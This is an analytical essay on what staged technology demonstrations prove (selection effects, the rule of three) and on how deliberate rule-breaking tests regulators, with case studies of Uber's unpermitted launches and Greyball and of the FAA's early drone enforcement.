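# Publicity demonstrations and deliberate rule-breaking: what they show about a technology and about its regulators

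## What a demonstration shows and what a breach tests

In a staged demonstration, a company shows its technology to the public and chooses the conditions, the editing and which attempts the audience sees. Companies stage demonstrations to win customers, investors and staff. In the 1980s, people at the MIT Media Lab described the pressure to do so as "Demo or die!" Eckel and Ernst (2023), in *Tech*, take the phrase to mean that those who do not show their technology to an audience may disappear.

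Some companies go further and break a rule they expect nobody to enforce, either to hold the demonstration or to launch the product itself. This has happened in ride-hailing, drones, self-driving vehicles and, more recently, artificial intelligence. Sometimes the breach is part of the business plan. The law professors Elizabeth Pollman and Jordan Barry use the term "regulatory entrepreneurship" for running a business whose plan depends on changing the law. Such a business may want customers on its side before lawmakers consider the issue.

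People draw conclusions about a technology from demonstrations and about its regulator from breaches of the rules. To test either kind of conclusion, an onlooker can ask how likely they would have been to see the same thing if the opposite were true. For example, a film of a robot succeeding is weak evidence that the robot is good if a film of a bad robot would have looked the same.

### Demonstrations and experiments

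Capability is being able to do a task at all, and reliability is how often attempts succeed in ordinary use. One genuine film of a robot folding a shirt shows that it can fold shirts, but gives almost no evidence of how reliably it does so. Its owner would need to know its reliability before leaving it alone with the laundry.

The sociologist Harry Collins made a related distinction between experiments and demonstrations in his 1988 paper *Public Experiments and Displays of Virtuosity*. People run an experiment to find something out, so the outcome is open, and specialists can argue afterwards about whether the experimenters did it properly. Organisers stage a demonstration to convince an audience of something they themselves already believe, and they prepare until they can count on the result.

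Britain's Central Electricity Generating Board sent spent nuclear fuel across the country by rail in strong containers called flasks, and much of the public was unhappy about it. On 17 July 1984 the board ran a 239-ton train into a flask at 100 mph while millions watched on live television, as the National Railway Museum's *Operation Smash Hit* recounts. The flask held, and Discover magazine gives the loss as 0.26 pounds of pressure out of 100. Collins and Pinch (2002), in *Crash!*, quote the board's chairman, Sir Walter Marshall, on the remaining doubters: "they're not going to be convinced by anything".

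By that day the board had good reason to know what would happen. Its engineers had been working since 1981, and *The Central Electricity Generating Board Flask Test Project* records over a hundred tests on components, model flasks and other pieces. Critics had objected that a model is not a real flask. According to The Railway Magazine's *When British Railways deliberately crashed a train*, the board had resisted full-size tests because of the cost, but in March 1984 it dropped a full-size flask nine metres onto concrete and steel anvils. The flask met the international requirements by a large margin, and the board then put the same flask in front of the train.

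So the crash was a demonstration in Collins's sense, and the organisers chose the conditions. The wagon lay on its side across a dead-end siding, with its wheel assemblies already removed and no buffer stops behind it. The broadcast did not show what would happen to a flask pinned against a bridge pier, or to one that fell from one of the railway bridges more than 40 metres high that flasks routinely cross. The crash was not a fraud, though. The earlier tests were decent evidence that the flasks were strong, and the board could have cited them without staging a crash. But few television viewers would have read the test reports, and by the museum's account the crash quietened most of the critics.

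Collins's other case went badly for its organisers. In December 1984 NASA crashed a remotely controlled Boeing 720 at Edwards Air Force Base in California. Its tanks held 76,000 pounds of kerosene with an additive that was supposed to stop the fuel from forming a flammable mist on impact. A Pan Am observer, writing in Air Facts' *Intentionally crashing a Boeing* (2016), recalled that NASA had fixed the remote-control bugs until it was confident it could fly the aircraft wings-level into eight barriers, which would slice open the tanks and leave the fuselage intact. Airlines and manufacturers were invited to watch.

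The aircraft came down left wing first, a barrier tore into an engine, and the fire burned for more than an hour. To anyone watching, the fuel additive had failed. Its defenders could answer that the crash had not gone as NASA planned and was therefore a poor test of the fuel. Specialists often have such arguments after experiments, but NASA had this one in front of an audience that had come for a demonstration.

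### Selection

Selection means showing only the successes from a larger, undisclosed number of attempts. If each attempt succeeds independently with probability p, then all n attempts fail with probability (1 − p)ⁿ, so at least one succeeds with probability 1 − (1 − p)ⁿ.

A robot that succeeds 20% of the time has a 0.8¹⁵, or about 3.5%, chance of failing 15 times in a row. A company that films 15 attempts therefore has about a 96% chance of recording at least one success, and on average it will have three to choose from. A less reliable system needs more attempts. One that succeeds 1% of the time has a 95% chance of at least one success within 299 attempts, which may take weeks of filming for a physical machine and perhaps an afternoon for software.

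Suppose the robot that succeeds 20% of the time has a rival that succeeds 99% of the time, and both companies make 15 attempts and publish their best one. The better robot almost certainly yields a film of a success, and the worse one does so 96% of the time, so seeing a success hardly helps a viewer tell them apart. If each company instead announces a single attempt in advance and broadcasts it live, the better robot succeeds 99% of the time and the worse one 20%, so a success favours the better robot by about five to one. The footage could be identical in both cases, but with the live broadcast the viewer knows that the company didn't pick it from several attempts and leave out the rest.

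Cuts in the film matter for the same reason. Suppose the task has five steps and the robot manages each one 20% of the time. An uncut film needs five successes in a row, which happens about once in 3,100 tries, so the company has about a 0.5% chance of getting one in 15 tries. If it can try each step 15 times separately and join the best clips, its chance of a complete film is about 84%. A long unbroken take is much better evidence than a montage, although a viewer still needs to know how many takes there were.

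These calculations assume that the film isn't misleading. If a person off camera is steering the robot, even the robot's capability is in doubt.

### Clean runs and the rule of three

A company can also show a long run without a fault, which is evidence of reliability, but weaker evidence than most people would guess. Under the statistical rule of three, if an event has not happened in n trials, one can be 95% confident that its rate is below about 3/n. The 3 comes from solving (1 − p)ⁿ = 0.05, which finds the failure rate p at which a clean run of n trials has a 5% chance. The solution is p ≈ 3/n because the natural logarithm of 0.05 is almost exactly −3. If 1,500 patients take a painkiller and none has a particular side effect, the trial supports only the claim that fewer than 1 patient in 500 will have it. Regulators require this calculation for side effects that never appeared in a drug's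 trials, according to *Exploring the scientific underpinnings of investigating safety signals*.

If a self-driving vehicle covers 120 miles without a fault, the drive is compatible, at 95% confidence, with a failure rate as high as one every 40 miles (3/120). For a commuter who lives 20 miles from work, that would average one failure every working day. The true rate may also be far lower.

Even this bound holds only for a single run that the company committed to showing whatever happened. A vehicle that fails every 40 miles on average completes a clean 120 miles about one time in 20. If the company makes 15 runs, it has a slightly better than even chance of at least one clean drive to publish. If it can choose which of the 15 to show, the 95% bound loosens to a failure about every 21 miles. Viewers seldom know how many runs a company made for a film such as the one the start-up Otto released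 in 2016 of its driverless truck in Nevada.

For rare and terrible failures, the required distances are enormous. In their 2016 RAND Corporation report *Driving to Safety*, Kalra and Paddock asked how far autonomous vehicles would have to drive to show that they kill people no more often than human drivers do, using a benchmark of 1.09 deaths per 100 million miles. Dividing three by that rate gives 275 million miles without a death. A hundred cars driving day and night at 25 mph would need about twelve and a half years to cover that distance. Kalra and Paddock concluded that test-driving alone could not supply the evidence on deaths and injuries before the vehicles went on sale.

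*Autonomous Vehicle Safety*, a message to a system-safety mailing list, fairly objects that this calculation ignores everything about a car except how many miles it has driven without an accident. Developers take precautions that justify some confidence in a vehicle before it sets off, so the better question is how much the miles add to that confidence. The writer, who had revisited the problem with colleagues, still found strong claims hard to prove, because the answer depends heavily on how much confidence was justified at the start.

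In the train crash, one flask survived one collision, which excludes, at 95% confidence, only failure rates above 95%. The board's engineers could reasonably be much more confident in the flask, since they had three years of tests behind them. A viewer who knew nothing of the tests had only the collision and the board's word. People who watch a company's film are usually in the same position. To change that, the company has to publish its failures and its number of attempts along with the film.

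### When breaking a rule pays

In the simplest account, a company breaks a rule when the gain from the breach, G, is greater than q × S, where S is the size of the sanction and q is the chance that the sanction follows.

Suppose launching a year early is worth $10 million. If the fine is $50 million and the chance of it is 10%, the expected cost is $5 million and the launch pays. At a 30% chance, the expected cost is $15 million and the launch does not pay. If the law caps the fine at $1 million, the launch pays even when the fine is certain, so closer monitoring cannot make up for the low cap.

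The values of q and S depend on the means of enforcement a regulator can actually use against a breach, such as a fine, a revoked registration, a recall or a court order, and on its regulatory resolve, which is its willingness to use them. Detection also matters, above all under self-certification, where the manufacturer declares that its product meets the standard and the regulator checks afterwards.

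A penalty-free rule is a binding rule or public promise that carries no fine, loss of permit or other sanction at the time it is broken. S is then zero, so any gain is enough to make a breach worthwhile. Such rules have been common for frontier developers, the companies that train the most capable general-purpose AI models. A developer may publish a safety framework, which sets out the dangers it tests for and the safeguards it will apply at each level, or promise to release each model with a system card, a document on its tests, risks and limits. Often neither promise has carried a sanction.

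The condition is crude. Some managers obey the law because it is the law, and a company that breaks it may lose customers or a regulator's goodwill at the next permit hearing. These losses and motives can be counted as part of S, though they are harder to measure than a fine. Studies of whether enforcement deters can show how closely real firms follow the formula. A more basic difficulty is that neither the company nor its rivals know q, and one way to find out is to break the rule and see what happens.

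### Reputation

Economists worked out the logic of such tests for a different contest, between an established firm and the rivals who might enter its markets. They started from a puzzle by the game theorist Reinhard Selten about a chain store with branches in many towns. In each town in turn, a rival decides whether to open a shop, and the chain decides whether to start a price war or share the market. A price war costs the chain more than sharing does. In the last town, the chain has no later rivals to deter, so it will share the market, and the rival enters. A fight in the next-to-last town would not change that, so the chain will share there too, and the rival, foreseeing this, also enters. The same reasoning applies to every earlier town, so the chain never fights. This conflicts with the intuition that the chain should fight the first few rivals to deter the rest.

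*Reputation and Imperfect Information* (Kreps and Wilson, 1982) resolves the puzzle by assuming that rivals think the chain might, with some small probability, be a strong type that prefers fighting. A rival earns nothing if it stays out, b if it enters unopposed and b − 1 if the chain fights, where b lies between 0 and 1. It therefore enters when the chance of a fight is below b, which is the gain-against-sanction condition with the sanction set at 1.

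In their equilibrium, a rival with n towns still to play, its own included, stays out if it believes the chain is strong with probability above bⁿ. With b at one half, that threshold is 1 in 2 in the last town, 1 in 4 in the town before it and 1 in 1,024 with ten towns left. So a 1 in 1,000 suspicion that the chain is strong is enough to keep rivals out while more than ten towns remain. A weak chain would also fight at that stage, because failing to fight even once would reveal its weakness for good, and every later rival would then enter.

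A chain that yields must therefore be weak, since a strong chain never yields, but an early fight is no evidence of strength, because a weak chain would have fought too.

Milgrom and Roberts (1982), in *Predation, Reputation, and Entry Deterrence*, reached similar results with a somewhat different model. They define a player's reputation as others' beliefs about its unknown characteristics. Others form these beliefs partly from the player's past behaviour and use them to predict what it will do next. A costly response to an early challenger is worthwhile because later challengers are watching, and a reputation is more valuable when its owner expects to use it more often.

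They also suggest that their methods apply to reputations in general, and it takes little imagination to put a regulator in the place of the chain and companies in the place of the rivals. The fit is imperfect. A regulator does not maximise profits, courts and politicians constrain it, and its leadership changes. Several details of the models carry over in a useful way all the same:

- A chain that cares little about the future yields to the first rival. A regulator whose head expects to leave within the year may be in a similar position.
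- Kreps and Wilson credit Milgrom with the observation that the chain can deter rivals even if all of them know that it is weak, provided that they are unsure whether the others know. A public breach that meets no response removes that uncertainty at a stroke, which a private suspicion among lawyers does not.
- Some rivals may gain from entering even if the chain fights. When the chain cannot tell which rivals these are, both sides have a reputation to protect and each may hold out at a loss, waiting for the other to give in. A company whose gain exceeds any fine that the regulator could impose is a rival of this kind.

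The result also depends on the details of the model. If the chain may be able to commit in advance to fighting, and rivals can misread whether it has done so, the reputation effect disappears and Selten's puzzle returns.

### Reading the regulator's response

Real regulators are less predictable than the chain store. A firm one sometimes misses a breach or lacks the staff to pursue it, and a lenient one occasionally acts. Suppose onlookers initially think a regulator is equally likely to be firm or lenient, and that a firm regulator acts on 90% of breaches and a lenient one on 10%. Out of 100 breaches, 50 would involve a firm regulator, which would not act on 5 of them, and 50 would involve a lenient one, which would not act on 45. The regulator is firm in 5 of the 50 cases without action, so when a company breaks the rule and nothing happens, the probability that the regulator is firm drops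 from 50% to 10%.

The next company cares how likely the regulator is to act on that company's own breach. The table gives both numbers, assuming that, for a given type of regulator, each response is independent of the previous one.

| What onlookers have seen | Probability that the regulator is firm | Chance that it acts on the next breach |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing yet | 50% | 50% |
| One breach, no action | 10% | 18% |
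| Two breaches, no action | 1% | 11% |
| One breach, action | 90% | 82% |
| One breach of a penalty-free rule, no action | 50% | 0% |

A rival whose gain from a breach would be 30% of the sanction obeys the rule while it expects a 50% chance of action. After another company's breach goes unanswered, the rival puts that chance at 18%, and breaking the rule becomes the better bet, although the rule, the sanction and the regulator have not changed. By failing to respond to the first company, the regulator also loses the second company's compliance.

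The figures of 90% and 10% are invented. A firm but slow regulator would also be silent a week after a breach, so a week's silence should change onlookers' views much less than two years' silence. Companies also tend to break the rules they expect nobody to enforce, so a string of unpunished breaches can make a regulator look more lenient than it would be about the rules that companies obey.

The last row of the table covers a rule with no penalty. Firm and lenient regulators would both do nothing when such a rule is broken, so inaction shows only that the regulator lacks the power to punish and doesn't change the odds that it is firm. If a regulator without sanctions could still issue a public rebuke, its failure to do so would give some information about its resolve, though less than a failure to impose a fine that was available.

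Onlookers often do not know whether the regulator has the power to act, because the statute is new or its wording is open to dispute. Suppose they put the chance that it has the power at 50%, the same as the chance that it is firm, and treat the two as independent. After one breach and no action, the probability that the regulator lacks the power rises from 50% to 67%, while the probability that it is firm falls only to 37%, compared with 10% when everyone knew that it could act. The ambiguity partly protects the regulator's reputation. It also leaves lawmakers unsure whether to pass a new statute, which would supply a missing power but do little if the regulator is unwilling to act.

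## Ride-hailing: Uber's launches in cities that did not allow it

Uber's app matches riders with nearby drivers, and the company keeps a share of the fare. When it started, many American cities capped the number of taxis, required a special licence for each one and set fares. In October 2010, a few months after the service opened in San Francisco as UberCab, city and state transport regulators ordered it to stop. The company dropped "Cab" from its name and carried on. *Regulatory Entrepreneurship* (Barry and Pollman, 2016) describes the same approach in other cities, later with UberX (UberPop in Europe), a cheap service in which people without a taxi licence drive their own cars.

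Occhiuto (2025), in *Regulators can determine the degree of disruption*, found that regulators in New York, Chicago and San Francisco all tried to block Uber at first, and that Uber ignored them. The company then gained approval in a different way in each city. California's state utilities commission claimed authority over ride-hailing from San Francisco's hostile city regulator and wrote new rules for it. Chicago's lawmakers overrode the city department that opposed Uber. New York's taxi commission fitted Uber into its existing rules for "black cars", which were stricter than the new rules elsewhere. In the chain-store model, one chain decides whether to fight, but several bodies can decide for a city, and a company that loses with one can try the next.

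### Portland, December 2014

Portland, Oregon, had resisted Uber for some time. Barry and Pollman recount that the company delivered free ice cream around the city for a day, which gave it a list of likely supporters, and that almost 1,700 people signed a petition to let it operate. GoLocalPDX's *How The City of Portland Plans to Fight Uber* reports that Uber opened across the river in Vancouver, Washington, in July 2014, that Vancouver took no action, and that Uber moved into four Oregon suburbs that autumn. "They basically forced their way into the market and surrounded us," Portland's mayor said.

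At 5 p.m. on Friday 5 December, Uber launched in Portland itself without permits. Its advertising featured a local man who plays the bagpipes on a unicycle, and guests at its launch party could send the mayor a postcard. More than 7,000 people signed a new petition in the first four hours.

On Monday, Portland's transport director ordered Uber to stop, and the city sued, asking a county judge to declare that its rules covered Uber and to halt the service until the company complied, according to a statement printed by the Portland Mercury (2014). The Week's *Portland sues Uber after 4 days in service* lists two civil penalties, for operating without a company permit and without a vehicle permit. The city threatened drivers with fines of $1,000 to $5,000, according to CIO's *Uber showdown in Portland escalates as city files suit*. It sent a separate order about Uber's advertisements, which,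 GeekWire reported, used the image of a famous Portland sign that the city had registered as a trademark.

Uber moved the case to federal court the next day, and the city asked for an emergency order against the company. Within two weeks of the launch, the two sides agreed that Uber would suspend the service for three months while the city updated its rules, according to Lorenzetti's *Uber drives out of Portland (for now)* (2014). The service stopped on 21 December, after 16 days. Uber received a permit on 24 April 2015 under a 120-day trial, which the council extended in August before adopting permanent rules on 2 December, according to the Portland Bureau of Transportation's *Greyball Audit Report* (2017). The city also dropped its cap on taxis and its fixed fares in 2015, according to the Associated Press (2016).

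By the standards of the previous section's model, the transport bureau was firm. It responded on the first working day and used nearly all its powers. But the sanctions were small for a company of Uber's size, and Uber stood to gain much more than 16 days of fares. It wanted a different law, and the city agreed to write one. A rival watching would have learned that Portland's regulator would act and, more usefully, that its council would negotiate. Lyft, Uber's main competitor, could join the trial on the same terms, so it shared in the gain from Uber's breach.

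The petition and months of operating in the surrounding cities had not brought Uber into Portland, whereas launching without permission produced a promise of new rules in two weeks. But many other cities were legalising ride-hailing at about the same time, and Portland might have done so without the launch.

### Greyball

Between 5.15 and 5.45 on the evening of the launch, a regulator from the transport bureau booked four Uber rides from a concert hall in the city centre. All four drivers cancelled. The city described this in its court filing, but the explanation became public only on 3 March 2017, when The New York Times revealed a software tool called Greyball.

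Uber used Greyball to identify suspected officials and show them a false version of its service. Fortune (2017) reported that the tool could ignore or cancel requests made near enforcement agencies or from accounts whose credit cards seemed to belong to government workers, and could show that no cars were available. Uber's general counsel had approved Greyball, which was part of a wider programme to exclude people the company believed were misusing the app. Uber used it in Portland, Boston, Las Vegas, France, Australia, China and South Korea. The Portland Mercury (2017) reported that a lawyer for Uber wrote that the company had been "deeply concerned" that Portland would fine its drivers.

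Those fines were the weak point in the business because they could deter drivers. If a driver has a 2% chance of picking up an undercover officer on a given evening, and the fine is $1,000 to $5,000, the expected cost is $20 to $100 an evening, enough to make many people stay at home. If Greyball screens out every officer, the fine stays the same but the chance of getting one drops to zero, and so does the expected cost.

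Uber's evasion of enforcement officers also made the record of fines misleading for everyone else. A rival who counted the drivers fined in Portland that fortnight might have concluded that the city was lenient, when its officers were trying to catch drivers but could not get a ride.

Uber banned the use of Greyball against local regulators within a week of the article, though its security chief said the ban would take time to enforce fully, according to Fortune. By May the US Justice Department had opened a criminal investigation, Reuters reported in *Uber Is Under Investigation By the Justice Department* (2017). In Portland's own inquiry, Uber gave two incomplete replies before admitting that it had tagged 17 accounts, 16 of which the bureau traced to officials, and had refused 29 ride requests.

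The bureau also checked whether the practice had continued after legalisation. Its officers inspected some cars by booking them through the app and others by walking up to them in an airport waiting area, where no software could screen them out. If Uber had been sending its best drivers to known officials, the app inspections would have gone better than the airport ones. The results did not differ markedly. The bureau found no evidence of evasion after April 2015 but acknowledged that it could not prove there had been none. It also wrote to 60 other agencies, of which 17 replied. Seven of these suspected that a ride-hailing company had used such software on them and four said they had evidence, but agencies with a grievance may have been more likely to reply.

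Portland closed its inquiry into Uber's use of Greyball in September 2017 without imposing any penalty. Uber admitted using Greyball only before April 2015, when the city's trial rules explicitly banned blocking officials. The bureau's report recommended a clearer rule, under which a company that deceived officials would face fines or lose its permit.

### "Too big to ban"

Barry and Pollman begin their account of the strategy with legal grey areas. A company can argue that a taxi code does not cover its phone app because the people who wrote the code cannot have had such an app in mind. Whether a court would agree matters less than the time the company gains by making the argument. The company may not need a new statute, because a credible promise from officials not to enforce the old one is just as good for business.

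To grow, Uber cut fares by 25% in San Francisco and Los Angeles and made up the difference to its drivers. By ordinary business standards this was an expensive way to find customers, but those customers were also voters who would complain if a politician took the service away.

When officials tried to restrict its service, Uber asked its users to complain. After Virginia's motor vehicle department ordered the company to stop, Uber sent users the contact details of the official involved, and hundreds emailed him within days. Uber also hired lobbyists, and within 48 hours the state's transport secretary had told the department to leave its drivers alone. In 2015 New York's mayor, Bill de Blasio, proposed capping the growth of ride-hailing companies at 1% a year. Uber added a "de Blasio" button to its app that purported to show the service under the cap, always with a 25-minute wait, and directed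 users to a petition. City hall received more than 20,000 emails in five days and dropped the plan.

Bradley Tusk, who advised Uber in that fight, said in Kellogg Insight's *How Uber Took Manhattan* (2017) that a win in New York would have the effect of "chilling bad regulation everywhere else". Uber was reasoning like the chain store that fights one challenger to deter others. The deterrent didn't last in New York, where the council imposed a cap in August 2018.

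Barry and Pollman think only some companies can do this. The business has to be able to add users quickly and reach them easily, and it helps if users use the product often and the company knows which politician represents them. Wealthy users also help, since American policy tends to follow their preferences. Sympathetic users, such as drivers who need the income, help too.

Whether rule-breaking works also depends on the law involved. A company can tolerate civil fines, but running an unlicensed money-transfer business can mean prison in some states, and payment start-ups have been more careful. Local rules are easier targets than national ones because local politics takes less money and a company can choose which places to fight in. The strategy works badly in court. Napster, the music-sharing service, gained users from the publicity around its federal copyright case, but it lost the case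 and went bankrupt. Kang argues in *Lawbreaking as Lawmaking* that popularity is little help against a private competitor with a right to sue, because the competitor does not need votes.

*Disrupting Regulation, Regulating Disruption* (Collier, Dubal and Carter, 2018) examines Uber's politics across American cities, state legislatures and courts. It found that Uber first successfully disregarded the existing rules, which stayed on the books. A fight over how to regulate the company followed, and it usually ended with separate rules for taxis and ride-hailing. Collier, Dubal and Carter call the outcome "challenger capture" because Uber largely won that fight. Many riders and drivers took part, but they had no independent organisation and depended on Uber or its opponents to speak for them. Drivers fared worse than riders. Their claims about pay and employment status went to court, where they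 had not succeeded by 2018.

### What riders learned

Uber's launches gave riders better evidence that the service worked than a film of one car arriving on time would have. Someone who has taken 100 Uber rides and reached the destination each time can be 95% confident, by the rule of three, that fewer than about 3% of such rides fail. Nobody picked those rides for their outcome, and the rider does not need to take the company's word. Unlike a film's audience, riders also had something to lose if the service failed.

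Riders' experience was much weaker evidence about the dangers that taxi rules exist to prevent, such as a driver with a violent record or a crash without insurance. If one ride in 1,000 ended in serious harm, a rider would have a 90% chance of 100 safe trips. If the rate were one in 100,000, the chance would be 99.9%. After 100 safe trips, a rider could hardly tell which rate applied, even though one is a hundred times the other.

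A whole city's records could tell them apart. Portland's transport bureau expected taxis and ride-hailing companies to provide close to seven million rides in 2017. If none of those rides involved a serious assault, that would put the rate below about one in 2.3 million. But the companies hold those records, and only seven of the 17 agencies that answered the bureau's survey collected any data from the companies.

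On the day Portland sued Uber, in the week of its launch there, Delhi banned the service after police charged one of its drivers with raping a passenger. The same week, the district attorneys of Los Angeles and San Francisco sued the company over its claims about background checks, which they considered ineffective without fingerprints. ABA Journal's *Three cities sue Uber, citing noncompliance with state laws and municipal regulations* quotes the Los Angeles prosecutor as saying, "It's not our goal to shut them down." By then, Uber's popularity may have protected it even from officials who doubted its safety claims.

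### Where it failed or cost money

The strategy quickly failed in Germany. In *Regulating Uber*, Thelen (2018) attributes the failure to the national taxi association, which soon took the dispute to administrative bodies and courts, where Uber's rule-breaking hurt its case and support from riders could not help. In March 2015 a Frankfurt court banned UberPop nationwide. Without city-by-city contests, Uber never developed the supply of drivers and the low fares that had won it loyal users in America. Thelen found that outside Berlin and Munich the nearest Uber could be hundreds of miles away.

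Sweden ended UberPop but adapted its taxi rules so that Uber could operate with licensed drivers. The debate there was mostly about unpaid tax, which united taxi firms, unions and the tax authorities and appealed to the public as taxpayers rather than as passengers. In France, Uber kept UberPop running after a new law made it illegal, and paid its drivers' fines. It closed the service in July 2015, and in June 2016 a Paris court fined the company €800,000, half of it suspended.

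London had more power over Uber than most cities because the company had to renew its operating licence there. Transport for London refused to renew it in September 2017, citing, among other failings, Uber's explanation of Greyball. A court granted a 15-month licence the following June. The regulator refused again in November 2019, after finding that unauthorised drivers had put their photographs on other drivers' accounts and carried passengers on at least 14,000 trips. In September 2020 a court gave Uber another 18 months. Uber could keep operating during its appeals, so the refusals never interrupted its service, but they gave the company strong reasons to change how it worked.

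The city council in Austin, Texas, required fingerprint checks for drivers, and Uber and Lyft spent more than $8 million on a referendum to replace its rules. On 7 May 2016 about 56% of voters voted to keep the council's rules, and both companies stopped operating in the city two days later. They returned in May 2017, when a state law overrode the city's rules.

Where the companies stayed and paid fines, the sums were modest. Uber and Lyft together paid about $4 million in Miami-Dade, Florida, before the county legalised them, according to Hughes's *Regulatory Entrepreneurship, Fair Competition, and Obeying the Law*. In 2024 Uber settled for $200 million with investors who alleged that the documents for its 2019 share sale had concealed an illegal business model, passenger-safety problems and growing losses, according to Labaton Keller Sucharow's *Boston Retirement System v. Uber Technologies,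 Inc*. Even if the whole settlement had been for the lawbreaking, it would have been about a third of 1% of the $60 billion at which investors had valued Uber by 2015.

### Was it wrong?

Hughes argues that in a democracy it is presumptively wrong for a business to break regulations deliberately, even bad ones. Every business expects other people to respect its property. Much of that property, such as money and shares, exists only because the law creates it, so the business is demanding that others obey the law on who owns what. Regulations belong to the same body of law, because they set the terms on which competitors may use what they own. A bar that sells to underage drinkers, for example, takes trade from the bars that turn them away. A company that insists on its legal rights while ignoring its competitors' therefore treats them unfairly.

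Hughes thinks it admirable to break a plainly unjust law, such as a segregation law, but treats taxi rules differently because reasonable people defend them. Hughes argues that a business has a conclusive duty to obey a rule if the rule has a reasonable, good-faith defence, if there is some democratic way to change it, however flawed, and if the business itself relies on substantial property rights. Hughes applies this to Philadelphia, where UberX operated in defiance of an injunction, and concludes that Uber acted wrongly despite serious doubts about the justice of the city's taxi rules.

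Kang replies that old rules protecting established firms can survive for decades because few voters think about them. An unauthorised launch forces lawmakers to decide whether they still want such a rule, at a time when the public has tried the alternative. Portland fits this argument well, since its council later freed taxis from caps and fixed fares too. Kang offers the argument only as a partial defence. The public may side with the regulator, as it did in Austin, and it works only where elected officials make the decision.

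Hughes and Kang are partly answering different questions, since a breach can be unfair to taxi owners and still lead to a better law. But they disagree about whether the ordinary democratic process was good enough. Hughes thinks a business with some political access must use that process even if it is flawed, and Uber, which could afford lobbyists in Virginia and television advertisements in New York, had plenty of access. Kang's best answer is that riders did not have that access, because they had no service to defend before the launches.

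That answer depends on the public and its officials seeing how the service really works. The button that always predicted a 25-minute wait is a reason to doubt that they did, and Greyball is a stronger one. When a company breaks the law openly, the city can at least inspect what it is being asked to legalise. Uber held a public launch party in Portland but turned away the inspectors, so officials lost the information that, on Kang's account, makes the lawbreaking useful.

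## Drones: a fined promotional flight and Amazon's television preview

Uber could lose in one city and try another, but anyone who flies a drone in the United States answers to one national regulator, the Federal Aviation Administration (FAA). When small drones became cheap, around 2010, the FAA held that nobody could fly one for business without its special permission, which it rarely gave. Two promotional films from those years tested that position. Raphael Pirker, a Swiss drone pilot, shot one over an American campus without permission, and Amazon shot the other abroad and showed it on American television.

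### Pirker's flight

On 17 October 2011 Pirker flew a Ritewing Zephyr over the University of Virginia. The Zephyr was a flying wing 56 inches across that weighed less than five pounds and sold for $130. Lewis Communications was paying him for video and photographs of the campus and its medical centre.

The FAA's allegations against Pirker are attached to the *Decisional Order* (2014) of the National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB), whose judges hear appeals against FAA penalties. The FAA alleged that he flew the drone through a tunnel with moving vehicles in it, under a crane, within about 100 feet of an active heliport, and straight at a person on a pavement, who had to dodge. The agency proposed a $10,000 penalty in April 2012 and in June 2013 ordered him to pay it. It was the first fine the FAA had sought for unsafe drone flying, according to AIN's *Pirker, FAA Settle Penalty for Alleged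 Unsafe Drone Operation* (2015).

For the purposes of his first challenge, Pirker accepted the FAA's account of the flight. His lawyer, Brendan Schulman, argued that the account made no difference because no valid rule applied to model aircraft. The FAA had already shown that it was willing to penalize such flights, so the case was about whether it had the legal power to do so.

### Why a policy notice is not a rule

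To make a rule that binds the public, an American agency normally has to publish a proposal, invite and consider comments, and publish the final rule at least 30 days before it takes effect. This can take years. An agency can also issue a policy notice, which tells its staff and the public how it interprets the law and plans to use its powers. A notice is much quicker because it skips those steps, but the agency cannot fine someone for disobeying it without showing that the person broke a statute or a properly made rule.

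The FAA had been relying on notices, one of which in effect banned flying drones for hire. In 1981 it asked model-aircraft hobbyists to follow voluntary safety guidelines. In February 2007 it announced that these guidelines did not cover business use, for which a drone needed a special airworthiness certificate. *What a Long Strange Trip It's Been* (Marshall, 2016) explains that private operators could get such a certificate only for research, training and marketing, and could not fly for hire.

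Judge Patrick Geraghty threw out Pirker's fine on 6 March 2014. He reasoned that if the 2007 notice was a policy statement, as the FAA had labelled it, it was not binding. If the FAA had meant it as a rule, it was invalid because the agency had not published a proposal or given 30 days' notice before it took effect.

The FAA replied that it was enforcing a much older rule, not the notice. That rule forbids anyone to operate an "aircraft" in a careless or reckless manner that endangers life or property. Geraghty was unconvinced, because the FAA had made a point of alleging that Pirker was paid, which mattered for the notice but not for the older rule. He also thought the FAA had always treated model aircraft as separate from aircraft, and that on its new reading a person who threw a paper plane could be liable. Finally, Congress had told the FAA in 2012 to write a rule for small drones, which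 suggested that legislators thought there wasn't one.

Phillips (2015), in *Drone Pilot Who Ruined the FAA's 2014 Has Settled His Case*, overstates the ruling's effect in recalling commercial drones as "completely legal and entirely unregulated" for a good few months of 2014. Geraghty had decided only one man's penalty, and the FAA appealed the next day and maintained that the appeal suspended the ruling. But operators had good reason to wonder what the FAA could do to them. Jim Williams, who ran its drone office, described its approach in an interview that Marshall quotes: "We have a standard letter we send." In July 2014 a federal appeals court considered a message of this sort, which had told a Texas search-and-rescue group to stop flying. The court dismissed the group's challenge because the message was only a warning and had no legal force, as AVweb's *FAA Drone Warnings Not Legally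 Binding* reports.

### The reversal and the settlement

The full board reversed Geraghty in November. The NTSB's *Opinion and Order* (2014) relies on the statute's definition of an aircraft, which covers anything that people invent, design or use for flying. The board thought this definition very broad but clear, and found nothing in it to exclude a machine without a pilot on board. So the old rule against careless or reckless operation applied to Pirker's Zephyr.

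The board said that the 2007 notice did not settle the question before it. It did not hold that the notice was binding, and it did not disturb Geraghty's point about notices. The decision instead gave the FAA another way to regulate the same operators. If a drone is an aircraft, the FAA can try to apply its other binding rules for aircraft, such as those on registration and controlled airspace.

The board sent the case back for a hearing on whether the flight had been careless or reckless, and the FAA (2014) said it looked forward to the answer. Pirker settled in January 2015, before the question was decided, agreeing to pay $1,100 without admitting a violation. Phillips called it probably "the hardest and most frustrating $1,100" the FAA "has ever earned".

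Like the chain store that fights an early rival to deter others, the FAA had spent far more on the case than the fine was worth, presumably because other operators were watching. Those operators learned that the FAA would fight for almost three years over a $130 aircraft, that it now had a ruling in its favour, and that Pirker's fine had fallen by 89%.

### Amazon's preview

On 1 December 2013, the evening before one of the busiest online shopping days of the year, the CBS programme 60 Minutes broadcast an interview with Amazon's founder, Jeff Bezos. The surprise he had promised was a set of eight-rotor drones and a film of one delivering a package. In the transcript, 60 Minutes' *Amazon's Jeff Bezos looks to the future* (2013), he was fairly careful about timing. He said the service was years away and couldn't start before 2015, the earliest date for the FAA's rules, which he thought was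 probably a little optimistic. He added: "But could it be, you know, four, five years? I think so."

Bezos did not mention on the programme that the film had been made abroad. According to Business Insider, Amazon and the FAA later confirmed to the Washington Post that Amazon had filmed there because of American restrictions. Amazon therefore got its demonstration without breaking a rule, and the Post took the trip abroad as a sign of how slowly officials were moving.

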